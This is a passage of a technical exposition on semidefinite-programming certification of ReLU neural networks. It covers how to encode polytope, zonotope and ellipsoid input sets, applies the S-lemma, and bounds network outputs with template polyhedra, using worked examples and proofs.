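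Sherali and Tuncbilek used the same trick for boxes in 1992. The two slacks of one coordinate, x_t − l_t and u_t − x_t, add up to the side length u_t − l_t, and they used this to argue that products of a given degree imply all the products of lower degree. Barros-González, González-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *A note on the convergence guarantees of RLT-based algorithms for polynomial optimization*, point out that Sherali and Tuncbilek's proof needs at least one side of positive length, an assumption that plays the same role as κ > 0 here.

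Brown and colleagues list linear input constraints among the components that DeepSDP leaves out. The identity above implies that adding the inequalities Hᵢx ≤ hᵢ to DeepSDP would not change its bound for such a polytope. Removing the linear input constraints from Brown and colleagues' own relaxation also weakened the bound less than removing any other component, and the bound sometimes stayed exact. But their relaxation treats slacks as separate variables, so the identity doesn't directly explain that result.

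A redundant row of H also adds no useful constraints. If an inequality follows from the others, its slack is a nonnegative combination of their slacks plus a nonnegative constant. Multiplying it by another slack produces only squares, products already in the family, and linear inequalities that follow from them. It makes sense to delete such rows first, since each adds up to m − 1 multipliers.

For an unbounded set like the quadrant, the linear inequalities are needed. Appending a row of zeros to H and a 1 to h includes them. The new row states that 0 ≤ 1, so its slack is always 1, and its products with the other slacks are exactly the linear inequalities. The description is then exact for every polyhedron.

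Splitting an equation aᵀx = b into two opposite inequalities causes the same numerical trouble as a fixed pixel in a box, because the product of the two is −(aᵀx − b)² ≥ 0. Qiu and Yıldırım keep the equation and also multiply it by each variable. The original equation and these products can all take multipliers of either sign. Where possible, solving the equation for one input and substituting is simpler.

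### A triangle in full

Take the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its inequalities are −x₁ ≤ 0, −x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, so

H = [−1 0; 0 −1; 1 1], h = [0; 0; 1], and the slacks are x₁, x₂ and 1 − x₁ − x₂.

The rows of H add up to zero, so λ = (1, 1, 1) works, and κ = 1. The three products are x₁x₂, x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂) and x₂(1 − x₁ − x₂), and the matrix is

P = [−2Γ₁₃ Γ₁₂−Γ₁₃−Γ₂₃ Γ₁₃; Γ₁₂−Γ₁₃−Γ₂₃ −2Γ₂₃ Γ₂₃; Γ₁₃ Γ₂₃ 0].

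To see that the description is exact, suppose x₁ < 0. The first two products require x₂ ≤ 0 and 1 − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. But the three slacks add up to 1, so they can't all be zero or negative. The other two cases work the same way. The linear inequality x₁ ≥ 0 also follows from the identity x₁ = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂), because every term on the right is nonnegative.

At each corner of the triangle, two slacks are zero, so all three products are zero. The boundary curve of every weighted sum of the products therefore passes through the three corners, just as the ellipsoids for a box pass through the box's corners. Equal multipliers give x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² ≤ x₁ + x₂, the smallest-area ellipse containing the triangle.

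Now add a neuron y = max(0, z) with z = x₁ + x₂ − ½. Its largest output on the triangle is ½. The program proves this bound with Γ₁₂ = 0 and Γ₁₃ = Γ₂₃ = ½:

½ − y = x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂) + x₂(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 2y(z − y) + (y − z)² + (y − ½)².

The two products sum to (x₁ + x₂)(1 − x₁ − x₂), so for this question the solver replaces the triangle with the strip 0 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. If we had enclosed the triangle in the square [0, 1]², no method could have proved a bound below 1.5, because the neuron outputs 1.5 at the corner (1, 1).

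For a triangle, the products form a complete family because every copositive matrix up to size 4 × 4 is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and an entrywise nonnegative one. This is not true for every polytope, and the three-dimensional boxes discussed earlier are a counterexample.

### Keeping only some pairs of faces

The number of products grows quadratically with the number of faces, so Fazlyab and colleagues suggest a heuristic for dropping some of them. The points with sᵢsⱼ ≥ 0 form two opposite wedges that meet where the hyperplanes sᵢ = 0 and sⱼ = 0 cross, and X lies in one of the wedges. If the hyperplanes cross at a point of X, then X touches the edge of its wedge, and they call the constraint tight. Constraints that are not tight can be dropped. Checking each pair means solving a linear feasibility problem to determine whether some x has sᵢ = sⱼ = 0 and no negative slack.

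They give no figures for how much the heuristic saves or how it affects the bounds. The proofs above use all the pairs, so their conclusions may not hold when some are omitted.

The heuristic can fail badly on a box, where any two faces cross inside the box unless they are parallel. Applied to a box in the polytope encoding, it would keep the 2n² − 2n products that Fazlyab and colleagues found unhelpful and drop the n products (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) that their box encoding is based on. For example, the neuron y = max(0, x₁) has a true maximum of 1 on the square [−1, 1]². The points (T, 0), where y = T, and (−T, 0), where y = 0, both obey the ReLU exactly, and each of the four remaining products averages to 1 over the pair. The average of y is T/2, and T can be arbitrarily large, so by the averaging argument used for boxes, the program cannot prove any finite upper bound on y.

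The problem also affects polygons whose corners are all right-angled or obtuse. A product sᵢsⱼ can stop points from spreading far in every direction only if the outward normals of its two faces are more than 90° apart. The heuristic keeps only pairs of neighbouring sides, and in these polygons the normals of neighbouring sides are at most 90° apart. Points spread evenly in all directions around a point of X therefore satisfy the remaining products on average, however far out they lie. In one example, Hu and colleagues enclose reachable sets in polygons with eight face directions, 45° apart. For an octagon of this kind, the heuristic would keep 8 of the 28 pairs, and none of the 8 limits the spread.

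The thinned description can also be inexact. Extending the sides of a regular pentagon produces a five-pointed star. At each tip, one slack is negative, its two neighbours are zero, and the other two are positive. All five products of neighbouring slacks are therefore nonnegative at the tips, so the thinned description includes these five points outside the pentagon. The linear inequalities are also no longer redundant, because the five remaining products cannot bound any nonconstant linear function of the inputs.

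Barros-González and colleagues found a similar effect in polynomial optimisation, where solvers also filter products to save time. In one small example, a standard filter keeps only the products of degree three. Because one variable is fixed at zero, the terms that should constrain the product of the other two cancel, and the relaxation becomes unbounded. Adding the products of degree two restores the correct optimum of 0. Qiu and Yıldırım prove that if the polytope is bounded, the linear relaxation with all pairwise products, including squares, is bounded too. The semidefinite program with all these products is at least as tight, so it is also bounded.

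A cheap safeguard is to add one combined inequality to the selected pairs. Setting Γᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ for all i ≠ j and using Σλᵢsᵢ = κ gives

Σλᵢ²sᵢ² ≤ κ².

This is an ellipsoid around X, and it needs only one multiplier. Together with the linear inequalities, it keeps the inputs bounded whichever pairs the heuristic removes. Range constraints on the hidden neurons would also restore a finite bound, but that bound would depend on how tight the ranges are. For a polytope with few faces, it seems better to keep every pair.

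### Zonotopes

A zonotope is the image of a cube under an affine map:

X = {c + Gt : t ∈ [0, 1]^q}.

The q columns of G, called generators, each stretch the set along a line segment. Three generators in the plane usually give a hexagon. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes a zonotope as the "shadow" of a higher-dimensional hypercube and uses c for the zonotope's centre. The formula above follows Fazlyab and colleagues, whose coordinates run from 0 to 1, so c is the image of one corner of the cube and the centre is c plus half the sum of the generators. Anyone who mixes up the two conventions would verify the wrong set.

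Every zonotope is a polytope, so the polytope encoding applies in principle. But a zonotope with ten generators in five dimensions can have 420 facets, so it is much more efficient to work with the cube of generator coefficients.

One way to do so keeps x as the variable and restricts the matrix P. Since [x;1] = T[t;1] with T = [G c; 0 1], the quadratic [x;1]ᵀP[x;1] becomes a quadratic in t with matrix TᵀPT. It has to be nonnegative on the cube, and the box constraints tᵢ(1 − tᵢ) ≥ 0 can certify that. With a nonnegative diagonal matrix Γ, the condition is

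TᵀPT + [2Γ −Γ1; −1ᵀΓ 0] ⪰ 0,

where 1 stands for the vector of ones and ⪰ 0 means positive semidefinite. P is now a free symmetric matrix, and the program has a second, auxiliary matrix inequality next to the main one. Fazlyab and colleagues write that any valid P satisfies this condition for some Γ, but their derivation proves the converse, that any P satisfying it is valid. The earlier example of x₁x₂ ≥ 0 on the unit square is valid but fails the condition.

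The other way is to absorb the generators into the network. Substituting x = c + Gt turns the first layer's W⁰x + b⁰ into

(W⁰G)t + (W⁰c + b⁰).

A zonotope input set consists of the points x = Gt + c with t in the cube [0, 1]^q. Substituting this expression for x into the first layer, W⁰x + b⁰, gives a layer with weight matrix W⁰G, bias W⁰c + b⁰ and input t. The rest of the network stays the same. The input set is now the cube, and its box encoding needs only q multipliers.

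Absorbing never loosens the bound, because any solution with the auxiliary inequality can be converted into a solution of the absorbed program. The conversion substitutes x = c + Gt in the main inequality and replaces the quadratic of P with the cube's quadratic, which is nowhere larger. If the generators span the whole input space, the conversion also works in reverse. For each x, minimising the negative of the network and output terms over the hidden activations gives a quadratic in x, whose matrix can serve as P. Both forms then prove the same claims, as long as they use the same neuron constraints.

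The choice therefore depends mostly on convenience and size. Absorbing is usually better when there are fewer generators than inputs. If an image of 784 pixels can vary only in brightness and contrast, the absorbed network has two inputs instead of 784. With far more generators than inputs, the auxiliary form may take less computation, because the main matrix inequality keeps its original size and the generators appear only in the smaller inequality.

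Absorbing also tightens the preliminary interval pass, because it preserves dependencies between inputs. Take the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which has the single generator (1, 1), and a neuron with input x₁ − x₂. In the original coordinates, interval arithmetic gives the range [−1, 1], so the neuron appears able to switch between active and inactive. After absorption, its weight is 1 − 1 = 0, so the computed range is exactly zero. Getting the same range with the auxiliary form requires a separate step that computes the first-layer ranges from the generators.

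When the claim involves the input, absorbing the generators requires substituting c + Gt for x in the output block as well as in the first layer. This is the case in the control problems of Hu and colleagues, where the next state is A_t x + B_t u + c_t and u is the control input computed by the network. The auxiliary form leaves both blocks unchanged, which makes it convenient for checking the same network and claim over many input sets.

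*Out of the Shadows* also uses constrained zonotopes, whose coordinates must satisfy further linear inequalities. After absorption, t ranges over a polytope inside the cube, so the polytope encoding applies directly. The products tᵢ(1 − tᵢ) should stay in the program even if others are dropped, because they limit how far the coordinates can spread.

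## Ellipsoids and norm balls as input sets

A zonotope is the image of a cube, and an ellipsoid is the image of a ball. An ellipsoid limits the total size of a deviation instead of limiting each input separately, so one large change uses up an allowance that many small changes could have shared. In formulas,

X = {x : ‖Ax + b‖₂ ≤ 1},

where A is a square matrix and ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean norm. Both sides of the inequality are nonnegative, so squaring it loses nothing and gives 1 − (Ax + b)ᵀ(Ax + b) ≥ 0. Expanding this and multiplying by μ ≥ 0 gives the encoding that Fazlyab and colleagues use:

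[x;1]ᵀP[x;1] ≥ 0 with P = μ[−AᵀA −Aᵀb; −bᵀA 1−bᵀb].

There is one multiplier, however many inputs the network has.

Engineers more often specify an ellipsoid by its centre c and a positive definite shape matrix Σ, as the set of x with (x − c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1. Its semi-axes are the square roots of the eigenvalues of Σ. To get the first form from the second, set A = Σ^(−1/2) and b = −Σ^(−1/2)c. In the other direction, Σ = (AᵀA)⁻¹ and c = −A⁻¹b. The matrix becomes

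P = μ[−Σ⁻¹ Σ⁻¹c; cᵀΣ⁻¹ 1−cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

Even papers by the same people use different conventions. In their tutorial, Fazlyab and colleagues write the ellipsoid with the shape matrix instead of its inverse. The matrix diag(4, 1) then gives semi-axes of ½ and 1 instead of 2 and 1.

### The Euclidean ball and the robustness margin

The ellipsoid with c = x* and Σ = ε²I is the ball of radius ε around an image x*, which is the input set for ℓ₂ robustness. An attacker can change one pixel by ε, or all 784 pixels of a small image by ε/28 each. A ball in one dimension is an interval, so the input set [−1, 1] in the running example is also an ellipsoid.

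Often the radius is the unknown. The robustness margin of a photograph is the size of the smallest change that alters its label, and a verifier looks for a lower bound on it. Putting ε² into the matrix as a variable seems to fail at first, because it would be multiplied by the unknown μ. But only the ratios of the multipliers matter, so we can fix the input multiplier and put a weight σ ≥ 0 on the claim instead. Writing ρ for ε², the program is to maximise ρ subject to

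M_in([−I x*; x*ᵀ ρ−‖x*‖²]) + M_mid(Q) + σM_out(S) ⪯ 0,

which is linear in ρ, σ and Q. If ρ > 0, then σ cannot be zero, because on the network's run from x* the first term equals ρ and the second is nonnegative. The claim therefore holds on the whole ball of radius √ρ. A classifier needs one such program for each wrong class, and the smallest radius counts. Any neuron ranges used in Q must be valid for the largest ball that the solver may return, so it is safest to compute them for some maximum radius and cap ρ accordingly.

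For the first layer, these ranges have an exact formula. Over an ellipsoid, wᵀx + β runs from wᵀc + β − √(wᵀΣw) to wᵀc + β + √(wᵀΣw). Enclosing the ellipsoid in a box before the interval pass would widen the ranges unnecessarily.

### When the ellipsoid is flat or unbounded

If A is singular, some direction d has Ad = 0, and moving along d never changes ‖Ax + b‖₂, so the set is an infinite cylinder. For A = diag(1, 0) and b = 0, it is the strip |x₁| ≤ 1. The encoding remains valid, but the network's output may grow without limit along d, in which case no finite output bound exists.

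When A is singular, b may also have a part that no x can cancel. If that part has length 1, the set has no interior, and if it is longer, the set is empty. With A = diag(1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the constraint reduces to −x₁² ≥ 0, the troublesome example from the discussion of the S-procedure. Ahmadi and Hall (2017) give a simple test in *ORF 523 Lecture 12*: the constraint holds strictly at some point if and only if the matrix P (with μ = 1) has a positive eigenvalue.

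A flat ellipsoid is bounded, but its Σ has no inverse. This occurs, for example, when two sensors always give the same reading. The remedy, as for zonotopes, is to write x = c + Bu with BBᵀ = Σ and ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1, and absorb B and c into the first layer. The new input set is a unit ball, which again needs only one multiplier.

### The S-lemma

Yakubovich's theorem for a single known inequality is called the S-lemma. Let g₀ and g₁ be quadratic functions, convex or not, and suppose that g₁(x̄) > 0 for some x̄. Then g₀ is nonnegative wherever g₁ is nonnegative if and only if some τ ≥ 0 satisfies

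g₀(x) ≥ τg₁(x) for every x.

An ellipsoid with nonsingular A can be encoded with g₁(x) = 1 − ‖Ax + b‖₂². At the centre g₁ equals 1, so the interior-point condition holds.

One of the proofs in Pólik and Terlaky shows why the averaging argument, which defeated the box constraints, has no force here. Let P₀ and P₁ be the matrices of g₀ and g₁, and suppose that no τ works. Semidefinite duality, which needs the interior point, then gives a finite group of vectors v₁, …, vᵣ with

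ΣvₖᵀP₁vₖ ≥ 0 and ΣvₖᵀP₀vₖ < 0.

So the group satisfies the constraint in total and violates the claim in total, although individual members may violate the constraint.

The next step remixes the group until every member satisfies the constraint. Suppose that pᵀP₁p > 0 for one member p and qᵀP₁q < 0 for another member q. Replace them by

(p + αq)/√(1+α²) and (q − αp)/√(1+α²).

The sum ppᵀ + qqᵀ and both totals stay the same for every α. As α grows from 0, the first new vector turns from p towards q, so its value under P₁ is zero at some α. We fix that α and repeat with the remaining members until no two have values of opposite sign. This process must end because each round leaves one more vector with value zero. Since the total is nonnegative, every member then satisfies the constraint by itself.

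At least one member v must still have vᵀP₀v < 0. Its last entry is nonzero, because [d;0]ᵀP₁[d;0] = −‖Ad‖₂² < 0 for every d ≠ 0. Dividing v by its last entry gives [x;1], where x lies in the ellipsoid and g₀(x) < 0. So the claim is false, which completes the proof.

With two constraints, the remixing fails because one α generally can't satisfy both. Yakubovich's original proof used the related fact that the pairs of values two quadratic forms take together make up a convex set in the plane. A line can therefore separate that set from the pairs that would refute the claim. For three or more forms, the corresponding set is generally not convex, which *The S-Procedure via Dual Cone Calculus* (2013) identifies as the main reason the lemma does not extend.

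### A complete family with one member

By the S-lemma, every quadratic function nonnegative on the ellipsoid is a multiple of g₁ plus a quadratic that is nonnegative everywhere. This one-multiplier family is therefore complete in every dimension, unlike the diagonal family and the pairwise products for a box. Minimising a quadratic over an ellipsoid is thus a semidefinite program of moderate size, while the same problem over a box is NP-hard.

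This also explains the bound of −1/8 for x₁x₂ on the square [0, 1]². The disc through the four corners has centre (½, ½) and radius 1/√2, and the minimum of x₁x₂ over that disc is −1/8. The two points outside the square that prevented a better bound lie on the disc's edge. In general, once the ratios of the γᵢ are fixed (and positive), the S-lemma makes the bound exact for the corresponding ellipsoid through the box's corners. The looseness of the diagonal family comes from the difference between the box and the best of these ellipsoids.

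### What the activation constraints take away

If each ReLU stays active or stays inactive over the whole ellipsoid, the test is exact for every quadratic claim about the output, because the claim becomes a quadratic claim about x with the ellipsoid as the only constraint. For a box under the same condition, the test is exact for every linear claim but not for every quadratic one.

A single neuron that can switch is enough to break this guarantee, because it adds its own constraints. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, derives when one neuron makes the relaxation loose. The problem is to find the input x closest to x̂ whose output max(0, x) is within a distance r of a target. For a target of 1, the relaxation is loose exactly when x̂ ≤ 0 and 1/(1 + |x̂|) ≤ r < 1.

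Take x̂ = −1 and r = 0.8. The output has to reach 0.2, so x must move to 0.2, a distance of 1.2. Zhang's geometric description of the relaxation gives a lower bound of only √1.08 ≈ 1.04. Two pairs of values show why:

| x | y | (x + 1)² | y(x − y) | (y − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.469 | 0.490 | 2.16 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| −1.029 | −0.010 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| average | | 1.08 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

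On average the pairs satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y² = xy, and their mean squared distance from the target is 0.8², so no proof from these constraints can certify a radius larger than 0.8. Each individual pair violates at least one constraint, and recombining the pairs, which worked for a single constraint, cannot make them satisfy all of the constraints.

Zhang's results concern the relaxation of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, which uses the same single-neuron constraints as DeepSDP but not the pairwise ones. For a single hidden layer, Zhang proves that this relaxation is exact under conditions on the weights, the target and r. Roughly, it tends to be exact when the network can produce the target output and r is small. With several layers, it is usually loose.

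The rule that several constraints cause a loss has exceptions, but they don't apply to networks. *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces* (2021) uses a theorem of Polyak that allows two constraints in three or more dimensions if none of the functions has linear terms. Pólik and Terlaky's version also requires some weighted sum of the three matrices to be positive definite. The ReLU constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x are linear, so the theorem doesn't cover them. *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming* (2026) gives conditions for larger systems, also using a convexity result.

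### Confidence regions for random inputs

So far, the guarantee has had to cover every input in X. Sensor noise often has no hard limit, in which case no bounded set contains every possible input. Fazlyab and colleagues instead use a p-level confidence region, which contains the random input with probability at least p.

Let the input have mean m and an invertible covariance matrix C, and let

D = (x − m)ᵀC⁻¹(x − m)

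be its squared distance from the mean, measured in units of the noise. If the input is Gaussian, C^(−1/2)(x − m) consists of n independent standard normal variables. D is the sum of their squares, which follows the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. The ellipsoid D ≤ χ²ₙ(p), where χ²ₙ(p) is the p-quantile of that distribution, therefore contains the input with probability exactly p.

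Without the Gaussian assumption, the mean and covariance still determine the average of D, which is the trace of C⁻¹C, or n. Since D is never negative, it exceeds a value R with probability at most n/R, by Markov's inequality. Setting R = n/(1 − p) makes this probability at most 1 − p.

For n = 2 and p = 0.95, the squared radius is 5.99 under the Gaussian assumption and 2/0.05 = 40 without it. The area of an ellipse is proportional to the squared radius, so the distribution-free region has about 6.7 times the area. For n = 10, the squared radii are 18.3 and 200, and the distribution-free region has about 156,000 times the volume. The Gaussian assumption therefore gives a much smaller region, but if the noise has heavier tails, that region may contain less than 95% of the inputs.

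The shape matrix Σ for the encoding is the squared radius times the covariance C, and using C alone would verify a much smaller region. In their experiment, Fazlyab and colleagues use a Gaussian input with mean (1, 1) and C = diag(1, 2), so the 95% region has Σ = diag(5.99, 11.98) and semi-axes of about 2.45 and 3.46.

A guarantee on this region becomes a probability bound for the output. Suppose the program proves that f maps a p-level region E into the safe set S_y. Whenever the input lies in E, the output lies in S_y, so

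Pr(f(x) ∈ S_y) ≥ Pr(x ∈ E) ≥ p.

The true probability can be higher, because inputs outside E may also produce safe outputs. For the neuron y = max(0, x) with a standard normal input, the 95% region is [−1.96, 1.96], which proves that y ≤ 1.96 with probability at least 0.95. The actual probability is 0.975, since every input below −1.96 gives y = 0.

One can find the best p, instead of testing a given one, by replacing ‖x − x*‖₂² with D in the program for the robustness margin. The largest ρ is then the largest squared radius that the program can certify. In the Gaussian case, p is the probability that a chi-squared variable is at most ρ. In the distribution-free case, p is 1 − n/ρ, which is positive only if ρ > n.

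### Intersecting an ellipsoid with a box

Noisy inputs often have physical limits too. For example, a perturbed photograph must still have pixel values between 0 and 1. If a confidence ellipsoid contains the input with probability p and the limits always hold, intersecting the ellipsoid with the box defined by the limits does not lower this probability. If the limits hold only with probability q, the intersection still contains the input with probability at least p + q − 1.

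Both sets of inequalities hold on the intersection, so the encoding is simply the sum

μ(1 − ‖Ax + b‖₂²) + Σγᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0,

with n + 1 multipliers. Take the unit disc and the box [−1, 1] × [−½, ½], and let y = max(0, x₁ + x₂). The disc alone gives the bound y ≤ 1.414, and the box alone gives 1.5. Together they give 1.366, the true maximum, reached at the point (√3/2, ½).

Some box multipliers can be left out. The ellipsoid extends √Σᵢᵢ to either side of its centre along coordinate i. If the limits lᵢ and uᵢ lie outside that range, as they do for x₁ in the example, the inequality for coordinate i holds on the whole ellipsoid. By the S-lemma, it then equals a multiple of the ellipsoid's inequality plus a nonnegative quadratic, so any proof that uses γᵢ also works with γᵢ = 0 and a larger μ, whatever the network.

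The limits matter most for inputs near the edge of their range. In an image of a handwritten digit, most pixels are black (value 0), and the ball allows them to become negative. Requiring a black pixel to be nonnegative cuts the ball in half, so doing this for ten black pixels leaves at most 1/1,024 of its volume. Shrinking the box first also helps, because a black pixel in a ball of radius ε < 1 can only reach ε, and xᵢ(ε − xᵢ) ≥ 0 is a stronger constraint than xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) ≥ 0.

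An ellipsoid can help even when it contains the whole box and so removes no points. The ellipse x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂² ≤ x₁ + x₂ contains the square [0, 1]², but adding it to the diagonal family raises the lower bound on x₁x₂ from −1/8 to −1/12:

x₁x₂ + 1/12 = ⅓(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² − x₂² + x₁x₂) + ⅓(x₁ + x₂ − ½)².

The ellipse has to be tilted for this to work. If its axes are parallel to the box's sides and it has the same centre, its inequality already follows from the diagonal family. *Finding Minimum Volume Circumscribing Ellipsoids Using Generalized Copositive Programming* (2018) recommends adding a redundant ellipsoid for a related reason. With linear inequalities alone, the S-procedure can prove a quadratic function nonnegative only if the function is convex. The ellipsoid removes that restriction.

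Keeping both sets of multipliers does not make the combined family complete, even for an ellipsoid cut by one linear inequality. On the half-disc ‖x‖₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≥ 0, the function x₁(1 + x₂) is never negative, but with one constant multiplier for each constraint the best provable lower bound is −½. Pólik and Terlaky show that, for a convex quadratic constraint and one linear inequality with a common interior point, the family becomes complete once the multiplier of the linear inequality can be any affine function of x that is nonnegative on the ellipsoid. Here 1 + x₂ is such a function, and it proves the bound of 0.

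For an ellipsoid with centre c and shape matrix Σ, the function uᵀx + u₀ is nonnegative on the ellipsoid exactly when √(uᵀΣu) ≤ uᵀc + u₀. This condition is convex in u and u₀, so a solver can search for the multiplier directly, but each linear inequality adds n + 1 unknowns.

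## Enclosing the outputs in a polytope

The last block of the matrix inequality, M_out(S), holds the claim about the output. The simplest claim is that every output lies in a half-space cᵀy ≤ d, where the vector c sets the direction of the boundary and the number d sets its position. The matrix for this claim is

S = [0 0 0; 0 0 c; 0 cᵀ −2d],

because [x; y; 1]ᵀS[x; y; 1] = 2(cᵀy − d). Substituting y = Wᴸxᴸ + bᴸ gives M_out(S). Its bottom right corner is 2(cᵀbᴸ − d), and its only other nonzero entries are (Wᴸ)ᵀc, which sits in the last column next to the last hidden layer, and the mirror image in the last row.

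The offset d appears only in that corner, and linearly, so we can treat it as an unknown and minimise it. Fazlyab and colleagues do this instead of fixing d and checking whether a proof exists. Each solve returns a d with cᵀf(x) ≤ d for every x in X, which is a certified upper bound on cᵀf(x) over X. If the solver stops early at a feasible point, the bound is looser but still valid.

Solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors may give the final matrix a slightly positive eigenvalue when it should be negative semidefinite. Suppose its largest eigenvalue is δ > 0, the multipliers have the right signs, and ‖v‖² ≤ R² for every input in X. The soundness argument then gives 2(cᵀf(x) − d) ≤ δR², so d + δR²/2 is a valid upper bound on cᵀf(x). R can be computed from the neuron ranges found in the preliminary interval pass.

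For the single neuron y = max(0, x) with x in [−1, 1], two solves give the exact reachable set. With c = 1, the multipliers from the earlier example prove y ≤ 1, the smallest possible bound. With c = −1, the claim is −y ≤ d, and d = 0 follows from the ReLU fact y ≥ 0 with multiplier 2, since 2y + 2(−y − 0) = 0. The two half-spaces intersect in [0, 1].

With several outputs, we choose directions c₁, …, cₘ, solve for each offset, and intersect the half-spaces:

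Ỹ = {y : cᵢᵀy ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, m}.

A polytope whose directions are fixed beforehand is usually called a *template polyhedron*. *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (2025) points out that intersecting two template polyhedra with the same directions takes little computation, because the intersection is the template polyhedron with the smaller offset in each direction. If two verification tools bound the same directions, we can therefore keep the better bound for each one.

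### One solve per direction

Each half-space needs its own matrix inequality, because combining two half-spaces in one inequality would add their quadratics and prove only the sum, c₁ᵀy + c₂ᵀy ≤ d₁ + d₂. Separate multipliers also keep the bounds tight. For the box [−1, 1]², the multipliers that gave the exact maximum for c = (3, 1) do not give the exact maximum for c = (1, 1), and the same is true with a network in between. The solves are independent, so Khalife and colleagues run them in parallel.

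Hu and colleagues require the directions as an input, rather than letting the solver choose them, because a minimum-volume polytope is difficult to find directly. The matrix inequality would allow both c and d to be unknowns, since S is linear in the two together. But c = 0 and d = 0 would then satisfy the inequality and prove only that 0 ≤ 0. Ruling this out by fixing the length of c makes the problem nonconvex, because the average of two different unit vectors is shorter than 1.

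The volume is also a nonconvex objective. Suppose the reachable set is the square [−1, 1]², and we look for the smallest enclosure of the form −1 ≤ c₁ᵀy ≤ 1, −1 ≤ c₂ᵀy ≤ 1. The choice c₁ = (1, 0), c₂ = (0, 1) gives the square itself, with area 4, and so does c₁ = (0, 1), c₂ = (−1, 0). The midpoint of these two solutions, c₁ = (½, ½), c₂ = (−½, ½), still gives a valid enclosure, but it is a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2) and area 8. In a convex problem, the midpoint of two optimal solutions would also be optimal.

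### What extra directions can achieve

Suppose the program has certified c₁ᵀy ≤ d₁ and c₂ᵀy ≤ d₂. Adding the two matrix inequalities gives a certificate for (c₁ + c₂)ᵀy ≤ d₁ + d₂, so the program's best bound for c₁ + c₂ is at most the sum of its best bounds for c₁ and c₂.

Solving for a direction c gives a bound on cᵀy at least as tight as any implied by a polytope with other directions, as long as the constraint families stay the same. Every bound the polytope implies comes from writing c as a nonnegative combination of the polytope's directions and adding up the offsets with the same weights.

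Second, the bounds for all directions together describe a single convex set. The best bound also scales with c, and a finite function with these two properties is always the support function of a convex set. Its value at c is the maximum of cᵀy over that set. As we add directions, the polytopes shrink towards this set but always contain it. The set contains the convex hull of f(X), the smallest convex set around the true outputs, and equals it only if the program is exact in every direction.

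Two neurons with the same input show how much the convex hull can add. Let y₁ = max(0, x) and y₂ = max(0, −x) with x in [−1, 1]. At most one of the neurons is active at a time, so the reachable set is an L, made up of the segments from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The four coordinate directions enclose it in the square [0, 1]². The direction (1, 1) cuts the square in half, because the program can prove y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1:

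(1 − x²) + 2(xy₁ − y₁²) + 2(−xy₂ − y₂²) + 2(y₁ + y₂ − 1) = −(x − y₁ + y₂)² − (y₁ + y₂ − 1)².

Together with y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0, this gives the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is the convex hull of the L. These three directions enclose the outputs more tightly than the four coordinate directions do.

Adding more directions does not help, because any half-space that contains all the outputs also contains the point (0.4, 0.4), which is a weighted average of actual outputs but not an output itself. So no single polytope enclosure can rule out both outputs exceeding 0.3 at the same time, although this never happens. Splitting the input set into [−1, 0] and [0, 1] solves the problem. Each neuron stays on or stays off throughout each half, so the program is exact there, and the two enclosures together form exactly the L.

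### How many directions are enough

A disc is the natural test case for a curved set, because no finite number of half-spaces describes it exactly. A disc of radius 1 has area π, and k equally spaced tangents enclose it in a regular polygon of area k·tan(π/k).

| Tangents | Area relative to the disc | Distance from the disc to a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.414 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.082 |
| 16 | 1.01 | 0.020 |

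The first doubling of the number of solves removes 22 percentage points of excess area, and the second removes only about 4. After that, each doubling divides the remaining excess by about four.

At a small distance s from the point of contact, the gap between a tangent and a curved surface is about s²/2. The points of contact can therefore be on the order of √ε apart while the gap stays below ε. The surface of a set in n_y dimensions has n_y − 1 dimensions, so covering it takes on the order of (1/√ε)^(n_y−1) tangents.

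Dudley proved in 1974 that the same number of facets is enough for every bounded convex set, smooth or not. *A Proof of Dudley's Convex Approximation* (Har-Peled and Jones, 2019) gives a self-contained proof. For a set of diameter Δ, this number is on the order of (Δ/ε)^((n_y−1)/2), with a constant that depends on the dimension. Halving the error ε therefore takes about 1.4 times as many facets in the plane, 2.8 times as many in four dimensions, and 23 times as many in ten.

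Dudley's bound is the best possible for a ball, but flat or elongated sets can need far fewer facets. *Optimal Area-Sensitive Bounds for Polytope Approximation* (Arya, da Fonseca and Mount, 2023) replaces Δ in this bound with the diameter of a ball that has the same surface area as the set, provided the set is at least ε wide in every direction.

In high dimensions, even a rough fit takes many facets. A square has 1.27 times the area of the disc inscribed in it, but a ten-dimensional cube has about 400 times the volume of its inscribed ball. *Hardness of approximation of centered convex bodies by polytopes* (Huang and Rudelson, 2026) reviews known results on such coarse approximations. A polytope with N vertices can match an n-dimensional ball only up to a factor of about √(n/log(N/n)), and by duality the same holds for N facets. Keeping that factor constant as n grows takes exponentially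 many facets.

The factor can be larger for sets without a centre of symmetry, and a reachable set need not have one. Huang and Rudelson construct convex sets for which the factor is about n/log N when one scales the polytope about the set's centre of mass. It is an open question whether another centre would give a smaller factor.

For networks with many outputs, fitting a polytope closely around the whole reachable set is infeasible, and Hu and colleagues recommend ellipsoids instead. But verification often needs bounds in only a few directions, and those bounds can be tight in any dimension.

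### Choosing the directions

Any list of directions gives a valid enclosure, even one guessed or chosen from samples, because the program certifies each offset separately. A poor choice makes the polytope larger. As with input polytopes, the enclosure is bounded only if every vector is a nonnegative combination of the directions, which requires at least n_y + 1 directions.

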